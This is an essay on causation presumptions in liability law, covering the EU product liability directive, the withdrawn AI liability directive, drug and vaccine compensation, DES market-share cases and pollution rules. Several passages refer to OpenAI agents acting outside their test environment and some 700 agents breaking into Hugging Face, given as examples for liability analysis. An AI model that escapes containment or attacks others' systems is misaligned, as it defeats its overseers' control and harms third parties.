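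The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but Article 10 does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. If the court hears the deployer's expert and thinks the frost and the valve are equally likely causes, the result could differ between member states, much as it could between Minnesota and North Dakota.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only a natural person, not a company, has a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid that person can take over the claim, so the neighbour's home insurer might well bring it.

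The damage must also be death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. A claimant can recover other losses only if they follow from one of these, so the neighbour could claim for a hotel while the flat dried out. The Australian who lost a place in a fitness class would get nothing under such a rule. Neither would a job applicant rejected by a defective system, since the directive does not cover infringements of personality rights or purely financial losses, as Cristina Frattone points out in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

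Damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes does not count. If the flat downstairs were a dentist's surgery, the dentist could not recover the €40,000 under the directive. The dentist could recover for a laptop also used for family photographs. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use appears to exclude them.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a heating agent for anyone to download would therefore owe the neighbour nothing under the directive. A company that built the hobbyist's code into a paid product would still be liable for that product. Software that a business gives away is harder to classify. Januschewsky, a small-business owner who builds software for his own business, suspects that the commercial context matters more than whether the software is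 free. The directive's definitions support that reading, since they cover products supplied "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity.

The most important defence for developers is the development risk defence, under which a company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company's own staff knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating its model could therefore lose the defence partway through the product's life if someone publishes a paper describing the flaw.

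The defence protects a company from liability for defects that nobody could find, but not for known defects that nobody can fix, so a general complaint that AI is unpredictable is not enough. If it was already known that models follow instructions to save money too literally, the developer in the burst-pipe case would probably fail. The developer might succeed if courts required knowledge of the particular flaw that made this model turn off this boiler. The directive does not settle how specific the knowledge has to be, and much AI litigation may depend on the answer.

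Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The directive largely removes this defence for software. A company remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, from machine learning, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

### A business that an agent hacks

Hugging Face would get very little from these rules if the July 2026 break-in happened again next year in Europe. It is a company, so it has no claim of its own. Its servers and data are for professional use, and much of its loss would be purely financial. The presumptions in Article 10 could not help, because there would be no claim for them to support.

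A developer might also avoid liability for a test like the one at OpenAI. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and putting a product into service means using it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. An American company's internal test of an unreleased model might count as neither.

Individuals affected by such an attack could be in a stronger legal position. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems and a patient was injured as a result, the patient might have a claim even if the hospital did not. Someone whose private files the agent destroyed could also claim, though the directive does not list copying or leaking files as damage.

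A business whose product is hacked could itself become the defendant. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in a company's smart locks and burglars damage the customers' homes. Under the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party exploited a vulnerability. If the flaw made the locks less safe than the public was entitled to expect, the lock company would owe its customers for all of the damage and would have to recover what it could from whoever ran the agent.

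The directive leaves other national liability rules in place, so a hacked business can still sue for negligence. It would have to prove fault and causation without the presumptions in Article 10.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have given such businesses some help. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it was to cover companies as well as individuals, and any type of damage that national law recognises.

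Its main presumption, in Article 4, was much narrower than those in the product liability directive. In a fault-based claim, the claimant must show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness led the AI system to produce an output (or fail to produce one), and that this caused damage. Article 4 would have let the court presume only the second step. The neighbour would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by failing to test the model with household devices, and that turning off the heating burst the pipe. The court could then have presumed that better testing would have prevented the shutdown. This would have filled a real gap in the neighbour's evidence, but probably not the largest one.

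The presumption would also have applied only if the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A failure to file paperwork with a regulator, for example, would not have counted in a claim for physical injury. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI system's output. The Commission gave the example of someone breaching a duty to limit where an AI system operates, followed by damage outside those limits.

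That example was written almost four years before the Hugging Face incident, but it fits the incident closely because OpenAI's agents acted outside their test environment. If a court had found that a developer breached a duty to contain its agents, the hacked company would not have had to show under Article 4 how the poor containment led to the attack. The company would still have needed a legal duty of the right kind and a national law that compensated its financial losses.

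Further conditions depended on the type of AI system and the defendant:

- For the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a claimant suing the provider had to prove a breach of particular requirements in that Act, such as those on training data, human oversight or cybersecurity. There was no presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.
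- For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. A home-management agent would probably have been in this group.
- Against a private user, it applied only if the user had materially interfered with how the system operated, or was required and able to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. A householder who merely switched the agent on would have been safe from the presumption. One who ignored an instruction to set a minimum temperature might not have been.

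A separate article would have let courts presume fault when a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. It would have covered only high-risk systems, so the neighbour could not have used it against the maker of an ordinary home agent.

The proposal made little progress. The European Parliament's running history of the file, *AI liability directive*, records that legislators suspended work on it until they had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent them an updated version that gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI, according to *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The firm describes governments as largely indifferent, and some people doubted that Europe needed the proposal once the product liability directive covered software.

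On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the withdrawal at a meeting on 16 July and that the official notice appeared on 6 October.

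### What critics wanted instead

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some merit, because the proposal left the meaning of fault to national law and allowed member states to keep rules more favourable to claimants. But fault-based claims over AI depend even more on national law without the proposal, so withdrawing it did not reduce the fragmentation.

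Some critics thought the proposal did too little. In an impact study for the European Parliament, published in September 2024, the law professor Philipp Hacker recommended covering general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for software in general, according to the Parliament. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have met Virkkunen's objection better than withdrawal did. Covering all software would also have spared courts from deciding whether a particular heating controller counts as AI.

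Andrea Bertolini, in a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, favoured strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the injured person. This challenges the proposal at its weakest point, because a presumption that carelessness caused the harm does not help someone who cannot prove that anyone was careless.

Frattone criticizes the proposal for relying on vague thresholds such as "excessive difficulty" and leaving basic questions about fault and foreseeability unanswered. Even so, Frattone expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses, since companies would have needed experts in each country's tort law anyway. The complaint about vagueness also applies to the product liability directive, which uses nearly the same phrase. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less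 demanding versions, although member states generally may not depart from the directive in either direction. Courts may have to decide whether those versions are lawful.

German industry objects that the product liability directive goes too far. In an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI complains that the new rules tilt a balanced system against manufacturers, create legal uncertainty and invite abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts more litigation and notes that the new law does not cap liability.

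The worry about uncertainty is fair, because much depends on words like "likely" and "obvious". The fear of abusive claims seems less well founded, because a claimant must make the claim plausible before getting any documents and must then satisfy one of the conditions in Article 10. The limits on who can claim also exclude the businesses with the largest potential losses. Nobody will know how the rules balance the interests of claimants and defendants in practice until courts have decided some cases.

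### Which products, and in which countries

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, even if they cause harm years later. If the householder's agent came out in October 2026 and the pipe bursts in January 2027, the neighbour would ordinarily have to claim under the old rules.

Under the recitals, a product that changes substantially through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as newly made available when the change happens. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law. If that law sets none, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but replacing the model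 with one that could control the boiler by itself might, and the updated agent would then probably come under the new rules.

By about August 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed their national laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

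National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. Finland has long excluded the development-risk defence and plans to keep doing so, while Germany retains the defence except for genetically engineered products. A developer that could prove its model's flaw was undiscoverable might therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland.

Austria is likely to miss the 9 December deadline. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill there by 4 December. A directive binds governments, so an injured person cannot ordinarily enforce it against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, someone harmed there may have to rely on the Product Liability Act of 1988, even if the agent that harmed them is new.

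## The record in medicines and vaccines

Patients who sue drug companies often struggle to prove that the drug caused their injury. Someone who has a stroke after months on a painkiller might have had it anyway, and there is no log of what the drug did inside the body. Legislators and judges have been easing this problem since at least 1980, so the record is longer for medicines than for AI.

Legal systems have tried four main ways to make it easier to prove who or what caused an injury from a medicine or vaccine. German law presumes that a drug caused the harm if it was capable of doing so. The United States publishes a list of vaccines and the injuries it presumes each one causes. Some American courts have divided damages among manufacturers by market share when nobody could tell which company made the pill a patient took. The EU's Court of Justice lets judges infer causation from circumstantial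 evidence.

### A drug that could have caused the harm

Section 84 of Germany's Medicines Act makes drug companies strictly liable for some of the harm their products do. For injuries since August 2002, section 84(2) also presumes causation if the drug was capable of causing the harm. The claimant must show a concrete possibility that the drug caused the harm in their own case, given the dose, the length of treatment, the timing, the symptoms and their earlier health. General evidence that the drug can cause strokes, for example, is not enough.

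The presumption does not apply if something else was also capable of causing the harm. The company must prove this alternative cause, but it too needs to show only a concrete possibility, not that the alternative was more likely than the drug to have caused the harm.

This exception decided a case about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in September 2004 after possible health risks became known. The claimant in *Arzneimittelhaftung* (2013), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, had a stroke after taking Vioxx for about ten months. He also had diabetes, raised blood fats and a rheumatic illness. A medical expert thought that Vioxx had probably contributed to the stroke, which would have been enough for liability, but that the man's other conditions could have caused it by themselves. The court assumed in his favour that Vioxx could have caused the stroke.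 He still lost, because his other conditions excluded the presumption and he could not prove causation without it.

The man objected that the presumption would be empty if a risk factor was enough to exclude it. The judges accepted that the presumption would probably have no effect in many cases. They reasoned that since a claimant has to show little to trigger it, a company should be able to exclude it just as easily, or companies would be liable on mere suspicion. But people who take a painkiller for months are often old or ill, so the exception will defeat the claims of many patients whom the legislature wanted to help.

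An earlier Vioxx case suggests that the presumption changed little. The claimant in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Arzneimittelhaftung* (2010) was 73 when he had a heart attack while shovelling snow in January 2002, a few months before the presumption applied. He lost under the ordinary rules because his age and the shovelling could explain it. If the heart attack had happened a year later, the same two facts would probably have excluded the presumption.

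Section 84(2) is more favorable to patients who took two suspect drugs, because the second drug generally does not count as an alternative cause. The two companies therefore cannot both escape liability by blaming each other.

### The Covid-vaccine cases

Claimants in the Covid-vaccine cases have to prove more than causation. The Munich appeal court explained that a company is liable only if the drug's harmful effects exceed an acceptable level or if inadequate labelling or product information caused the harm (OLG München, 2025). A court can therefore reject a claim because the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, even if the vaccine caused the injury. A claim that fails for this reason is not evidence about the presumption.

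Other claims have failed on causation. LG Koblenz, a regional court, found that a woman suing over BioNTech's vaccine had not adequately explained how it caused her health problems, some of which she had before the vaccination.

Much of the recent litigation concerns a companion rule, section 84a, which lets patients demand a company's information about a drug's effects. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auskunftsverfahren zur Vorbereitung von Ersatzansprüchen aus Arzneimittelhaftung* (2015) required claimants to show only that the drug was a plausible cause. Ten years later, the Munich court still required them to show from the outset that the drug was the likelier cause.

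The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the stricter test on 9 March 2026, in a case brought by a woman who went deaf in one ear after receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine. According to osna.fm, a patient can be entitled to the information even if the evidence points more towards other causes. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesgerichtshof* reports that the court did not decide whether she should receive damages.

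The ruling has made it easier to get information, but patients still have to organise their own evidence. In OLG München's *Auskunftsanspruch nach § 84a AMG* (2026), issued five weeks later, the judges applied the new test to a man whose medical records were out of order, partly illegible and in places upside down. They gave him until 10 May to set out his medical history properly. Brussels Signal's *German court reopens BioNTech Covid vaccine damages case* (2026) reports that on 21 April the appeal court in Hamm told a lower court to re-examine another man's claim.

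The appeal court in Bamberg had already ordered AstraZeneca in 2024 to disclose what it knew about a rare clotting disorder. The Oberlandesgericht Bamberg's *Arzneimittelhaftungsprozess gegen „AstraZeneca“* (2026) announced in January that the court had cancelled the date for its judgment and commissioned another medical report. None of these decisions awarded damages, but the right to information has allowed some claims to continue, which the presumption did not do for the Vioxx claimant who had a stroke.

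The Bundesgerichtshof's latest vaccine rulings, from November 2026, concern other questions. One held that a legal-expenses insurer could not refuse to fund a claim merely because the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Melcher and Krefting (2026) reported the other, on errors in giving the vaccine, in *BGH-Urteil* on 30 November. *Bund haftet für Corona-Impfschäden*, from APOTHEKE ADHOC, explains that patients who blame a faulty vaccination at a doctor's practice under the August 2021 vaccination rules must sue the federal government.

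### A published list of injuries

In 1986 the US Congress created a compensation programme for people injured by vaccines. Claimants bring their cases against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and specialist judges called special masters decide them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

The programme's Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms of each must appear. For example, it covers a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine. A claimant who meets the requirements for a listed injury does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

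The government can rebut the presumption by proving that something unrelated to the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The statute does not let it rely on an unknown or hypothetical cause. Rebutting this presumption is much harder than excluding the German one. The Vioxx claimant with diabetes would probably have benefited from this rule, because the expert's evidence showed only that his other conditions *could* have caused the stroke.

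For an unlisted injury, or a listed one that appears too late, the claimant must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. Since a 2005 appeals court decision, *Althen*, claimants can do this with a sound medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, even if no published study confirms the link. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses, whereas the government would lose if the injury were listed and had appeared in time.

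The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, publishes current figures in *Data & Statistics* (2026). By 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. It had paid out about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees.

Recent claimants have done better than these totals suggest. Of the 14,970 decided claims filed between 2006 and 2024, 74% received compensation. The lifetime totals include more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, which is not a listed injury. Many of these claims were dismissed after the test cases failed.

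The compensated claims from 2006 to 2024 ended in three ways:

| How the claim ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 6,506 | 59% |
| Government conceded | 4,010 | 36% |
| Court decided for the claimant | 534 | 5% |
| All compensated claims | 11,050 | 100% |

The figures do not show how much the list helped. A settlement involves no finding about causation, and the government may concede a claim because the injury meets the Table's requirements or because the evidence convinces it. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives newer figures with the same limitation. Between June 2024 and November 2025, 1,452 of 1,713 decided claims received compensation. The government had conceded 592 of those 1,452, and the other 860 could include both listed and unlisted injuries.

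In March 2017, the government added two common subjects of claims to the list: Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccines and shoulder injuries from badly placed injections. This change offers a rough test of whether listing an injury greatly improves a claimant's chances. If it does, the share of decided claims that received compensation should probably have risen. HRSA's annual figures show that the share fell from 80% in the 2016 fiscal year, before the change, to between 74% and 77% in each of the next four.

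This is weak evidence, because claims take two or three years to decide and the longer list may have attracted weaker claims. The government was also already paying many such claims, so the list may mainly have saved those claimants time and argument, which would still be a benefit.

### The list, the fund and the shield

The American programme does much more than presume causation, so the effect of the presumption is hard to isolate. A tax on each vaccine dose funds the awards, and the programme also pays lawyers in many cases that their clients lose. The same law gives manufacturers protection against lawsuits, which the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) distinguishes from the compensation scheme.

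Congress acted because lawsuits were disrupting the supply of vaccines. The Supreme Court recalled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that claimants filed nine product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping-cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), by the economist Richard Manning, attributed most of a steep rise in the vaccine's price to litigation.

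These companies faced ordinary lawsuits, without the Table's presumption. Their experience is a fair warning that liability can drive a useful product off the market, especially a cheap one sold to millions of people. But the later recovery cannot show that manufacturers can cope with presumptions, because the shield means they rarely face one, and the fund pays when a special master wrongly presumes that a vaccine caused an injury.

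The 1986 law required doctors to report certain vaccine reactions, which gave regulators more information whether or not anyone claimed compensation. So better monitoring since then is not evidence that the presumption made manufacturers more careful.

A second American fund shows that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits does not guarantee compensation for injured people. It covers emergency measures such as Covid vaccines, whose makers also have broad protection from lawsuits. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the fund had decided 8,004 claims by 1 June 2026 and found 149 eligible, under 2%. It has no list of injuries for Covid vaccines. It also requires stronger medical evidence than the first fund, gives claimants only a year to file and does not pay their lawyers, so the gap between 2% and 74% greatly overstates how much a list helps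 claimants.

The German reform is also hard to study because in 2002 the legislature introduced the presumption, the right to information and damages for pain and suffering under section 84 all at once. A rise in drug prices afterwards could have come from any of these changes or from something else. Since the presumption has often had no effect, it probably had little influence on prices or research.

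### When nobody knows whose pill it was

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Years later, some of the women's daughters developed cancer. The daughters could show that DES had harmed them, but around 200 companies had made it, often to the same formula, and after so long few families could find out which company had made the mother's pills and so which one to sue.

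In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that if a claimant sued companies that together had a substantial share of the DES market, each would owe a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after the claimant was born.

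New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by national market share and held a company liable even if it proved that the mother had taken another company's pills. Only a company that had not sold DES for use in pregnancy could avoid paying.

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, made DES, and a claimant has losses of $1 million. Company D has since dissolved, and company B can prove that it did not make the pills the claimant's mother took.

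| | Market share | California, without B's proof | California, with B's proof | New York, with B's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Company B | 30% | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Company C | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Company D | 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Claimant receives | | $900,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

The figures apply if the court does not increase the other companies' shares to make up for B or D. The claimant then bears the loss.

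New York's rule makes more sense over many cases, though it looks unfair to company B. If 1,000 women suffered the same injury, A's pills probably harmed about 400 of them. Paying 40% of every claim costs A about as much as paying 400 claims in full. Each company therefore pays for roughly the amount of harm it did, but its payments are spread across all the women instead of going only to those it harmed.

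Market-share liability works only if every company's product is equally dangerous. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because guns are not identical and their makers do not all create the same risk. Under the DES rules, the daughters also still had to prove that DES had caused their illness. This was easier for those with a cancer that is otherwise very rare in young women.

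### Serious, specific and consistent evidence

The European case left more to the judge. Bristows' *European Court says scientific proof of causation is not required* (2017) describes J.W., a Frenchman who received a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999, developed multiple sclerosis shortly afterwards and died in 2011. Research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. The claimants relied on the short time between the vaccination and the disease, and on the lack of any family history of it.

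French judges disagreed about what these facts proved. According to an adviser's opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a court in Nanterre upheld the claim. The appeal court in Versailles accepted a presumption of causation but did not think the facts showed that the vaccine was defective. France's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment, and an appeal court in Paris then rejected the claim because there was no scientific consensus on causation.

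The case eventually reached the Court of Justice, which held that judges may find a defect and a causal link without scientific proof if the evidence is "serious, specific and consistent". According to the press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), facts such as the timing of the illness, the lack of personal or family history and a significant number of similar reported cases may together be enough. But the judge must also consider the company's evidence, and the vaccine must be the most plausible explanation for the illness.

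The Court did not allow national law to treat certain facts as automatic proof of causation while the science was unsettled. EU law then required the claimant to prove causation, and an automatic presumption would have made the company disprove it before the judge had weighed the evidence. A member state therefore could not have adopted a list like the American one for such cases. The presumptions in Article 10 of the new directive are different because the EU legislature itself created them.

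The claim failed even under the more flexible rule, when the Court of Cassation upheld the Paris court's decision in October 2017. A legislature might understandably prefer a list, since the claim had succeeded in Nanterre and failed in Paris on the same facts.

### What carries over to agents

The four designs ask different things of the claimant and the company:

| Design | What the claimant proves | What follows | How the defendant can answer | Record |
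|---|---|---|---|---|
| German section 84(2) | The drug was capable of causing this injury | Court presumes causation | Something else was also capable of causing it | Often no effect; the claimant in the 2013 Vioxx ruling lost |
| US Vaccine Injury Table | A listed injury within the listed time | Court presumes causation | Something unrelated more likely than not caused it | 74% of decided claims from 2006–2024 paid, but this includes unlisted injuries |
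| DES cases | DES caused the injury, but the maker is unknown | Each company owes its market share | California: it could not have made the pills. New York: it did not sell DES for pregnancy | Claimants can recover without identifying the maker |
| *W v Sanofi Pasteur* | Serious, specific and consistent evidence | Judge may infer a defect and causation | Evidence for a more plausible explanation | Courts disagreed; the claim failed |

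The German design would be a poor model for agents because almost every accident involving one has another possible cause, such as a vague instruction, a bad setting or an old valve. If the valve in the burst-pipe case could have failed that week on its own, the neighbour would lose the presumption, as the man with diabetes did.

The American rule on rebuttal would help the neighbour more, because the company would have to prove that the valve was the more likely cause, as in North Dakota. Some companies would then pay for harm they did not cause. The Bundesgerichtshof had reason to connect the two halves of the German rule, because a presumption that is easy to trigger and hard to rebut would be liability on suspicion. A better rule would have a narrow trigger, as the American list does, and require a strong rebuttal.

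A list for agents might include an entry for pipes that burst within 48 hours of an agent turning off the heating in freezing weather. The neighbour would still need the deployer's log, but would not need to rule out the valve as the cause. Similar entries could cover agents that delete files or pay the wrong person.

Such a list would need better evidence than regulators now have. Drug companies compare patients who take a medicine with similar patients who do not, and doctors know roughly how common most illnesses are without the medicine. Manufacturers distributed more than 5.6 billion doses of the listed vaccines in the United States between 2006 and 2024, so researchers had a chance to detect even rare reactions. Nobody has comparable figures for agents, and developers may replace a model before anyone has collected them. Some failures may also happen only once. No regulator could have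 listed an attack by 700 cooperating agents before the break-in at Hugging Face, and listing it afterwards might not help if no similar attack happens again.

*W v Sanofi Pasteur* is more useful for these new failures because it allows a judge to consider whatever evidence exists. In the burst-pipe case, this might include the few hours between the shutdown and the burst, the absence of earlier leaks, and reports that the same model had turned off other people's heating. But the claimant in an unprecedented case will have no similar reports, and judges may disagree about the other evidence as much as the French courts did.

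Harm caused by an agent is also easier to prove in some ways than harm caused by a drug. An investigator can see from a reliable log that an agent turned off the heating, but nobody can watch a painkiller contribute to a stroke. An expert may also be able to test the agent again, and although one repeat proves little, many can reveal a pattern. Suppose the agent turns off the heating in 300 of 1,000 simulated winter holidays, but in only 20 of 1,000 once the expert adds a safeguard that the developer left out. That would be good evidence that the omission mattered. A doctor could not run the same test on a patient who had already had a stroke.

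The test depends on the developer keeping the exact model and the deployer keeping its settings and the householder's instruction. An incident in which hundreds of agents influenced one another would be much harder to recreate. The German right to information could therefore be worth copying, particularly the Bundesgerichtshof's rule that a plausible link is enough to invoke it. Claimants would need access to the model and its settings as well as documents.

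Market-share liability is the least useful rule here. It could help if an unidentified agent damaged a company's systems and the evidence showed only that it ran on one of four models. But the models would differ in their safeguards and in how readily they attacked other people's computers, so a developer with a cautious model and a large market share could pay more than a careless developer with a small one. The German rule about patients who took two drugs better fits most agent cases, in which the companies are known but blame each other. In the burst pipe case, it would prevent the developer from escaping the presumption by blaming the deployer's settings, and the deployer from escaping it by blaming the model.

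## The record in pollution and mining damage

A family whose well water turns cloudy may suspect the company drilling for gas nearby, but groundwater can be bad for natural reasons, and few households have tested theirs. Pennsylvania, Germany, the Netherlands and China have tried to help such claimants by presuming that the company caused the damage.

| Rule | What sets off the presumption | How the company can escape it |
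|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, section 3218 of the oil and gas law | Pollution of a water supply within a set distance of a new well and a set time | Prove one of five defences |
| Germany, sections 6 and 7 of the Environmental Liability Act | An installation capable of causing the damage | Proper operation, or another possible cause |
| Netherlands, article 6:177a of the Civil Code | Damage that could by its nature come from Groningen gas extraction | Show another cause |
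| China, article 1230 of the Civil Code | Pollution and damage, though courts usually want more | Prove that the pollution did not cause the damage |

On paper the Chinese rule looks the most generous of the four. It has not worked out that way.

### Pennsylvania: testing the water before drilling

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Oil and Gas (58 Pa.C.S.)* (2012) overhauled the state's drilling law during the shale gas boom. Section 3218 presumes that a well's operator is responsible for pollution of a nearby water supply. For "unconventional" wells, mostly those that release gas by fracturing shale, the presumption applies if the water supply is within 2,500 feet of the vertical part of the well and becomes polluted within a year of the operator's last work at the well. For conventional wells the limits are 1,000 feet and six months, the same as under the older statute, *58 Pa. Stat.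 § 601.208*.

Suppose a company finishes fracturing a shale well in March, and in October a family 2,000 feet away finds methane in its water. The family does not have to hire a geologist to trace the gas. Under the older limits, the home would have been too far from the well and the methane found too late. The wider radius takes in about six times as much land.

To escape the presumption, the operator must "affirmatively prove" a defence, so it bears the burden of persuasion. It can show that the water supply was too far from the well, that the pollution came too late, or that something other than the drilling caused it. It can also show that a water test before drilling found the pollution already there, or that the owner refused to allow a test. Careful drilling is not a defence. Any one of the five defences is enough, according to draft guidance from the state's environment department,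 Pennsylvania DEP (2018).

An operator that wants to rely on a test must use an independent certified laboratory and send the results to both the department and the owner, so it cannot withhold an unfavorable result. It must also warn the owners of water supplies near an unconventional well, in writing, that they may lose the presumption if they refuse a test.

The law does not require operators to test for pollution before drilling, but it gives them a strong reason to test at houses near the well. Suppose one house is 2,400 feet from a new shale well and another is 2,600 feet away. The operator will be presumed responsible for any pollution at the nearer house in the next year. A test that finds existing pollution there would clear the operator, and a clean result would do it little harm, because it would have been presumed responsible anyway. At the farther house, the family would have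 to prove its case, and the operator is better off not testing because a clean result would give the family evidence that the pollution was not there before drilling.

Under the older limits, most operators sampled every drinking water supply within 1,000 feet of their drilling to preserve their defence. The presumption covered the same distance, so operators seem to have been responding to it. Testing probably spread outwards when the limit moved to 2,500 feet, though this is inferred from the incentive and has not been measured.

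A single test before drilling is limited evidence because groundwater also changes for reasons unrelated to gas. A Pennsylvania State University study of 233 private water wells, reported by Rizzo (2011), accounted for this by comparing wells sampled before and after drilling with control wells that had no drilling nearby. An operator's baseline test has no control, so it can show that pollution is older than the drilling, but if clean water later turns bad, it cannot show that the drilling was to blame. The presumption means the family does not have to prove that it was.

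The family can also seek a remedy without suing. Under *25 Pa. Code § 78a.51*, the department must start investigating within 10 days of a complaint and decide within 45. If it finds or presumes the operator responsible, it orders the operator to restore or replace the supply. In the meantime, the operator must provide temporary water to any household that falls within the presumption's limits and has no other ready source. The remedy is water rather than money, and victims can still go to court for other losses.

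This procedure costs the family little, but it is hard to say how many families have received water because of the presumption. The statute requires the department to publish confirmed cases of contamination from hydraulic fracturing. Even a complete list would not show that number, because the department can also find an operator responsible on ordinary evidence, without the presumption.

It is harder still to tell whether operators drilled more carefully. Because care is no defence, operators can avoid paying only by not polluting or by having a good record of the water's condition before drilling, and testing the water is much easier than avoiding pollution. The presumption also doesn't cover pollution from building the well site (Pennsylvania DEP slides), so it gives operators no extra reason to take care at that stage.

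### Germany: the exemption for proper operation

Germany's Environmental Liability Act came into force on 1 January 1991, following several competing bills (*Grundzüge des neuen Umwelthaftungsgesetzes*, 1992). It makes the operators of certain industrial installations strictly liable for damage they cause through the environment. Under section 6(1), an installation that was capable of causing the damage in the circumstances of the case is presumed to have caused it (text published by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2017).

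The later presumption for medicines follows the same pattern, including the exception for other possible causes that defeated the Vioxx claimant. The environmental presumption also does not apply if the operator ran the installation properly, meaning it complied with its special operating duties and nothing went wrong with the plant. These duties come mainly from permits, official orders and environmental laws. If those require monitoring, the Act presumes compliance when the operator carried out the checks and they showed no sign of a breach.

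Suppose people living near a foundry find the paint on their cars pitted. They can use the presumption if the foundry's filter failed that week, but not if the filter worked and the emissions stayed within the permit, even though permitted dust can damage paint too. Without the presumption, the foundry would still be strictly liable in principle, but the neighbours would have to prove causation in the ordinary way. And under section 5, the operator of a properly run installation owes nothing for property damage that is insignificant, or that people in the area can reasonably be expected to put up with.

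The exemption has some justification. A plant that breaches its permit usually emits more than one that complies, so a breach makes it somewhat more likely that the plant caused the harm. But regulators set emission limits for many reasons, including cost, and a plant that complies can still damage its neighbours' cars or lungs.

Claimants have made little use of the presumption, probably largely because of how the Act is structured. The presumption is available when a plant has broken down or breached its duties and no other cause is plausible. In those cases the claimant often already has fairly good evidence, such as a known release on a known date and damage downwind. The presumption is unavailable where claimants most need it, in cases of slow damage from several plants that all kept to their permits.

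Legislators were warned of this before the Act passed. According to an alternative bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, most environmental damage comes from combined emissions that nobody can trace to a particular polluter. The bill proposed strict liability together with a public compensation system. The Act included strict liability but no compensation fund.

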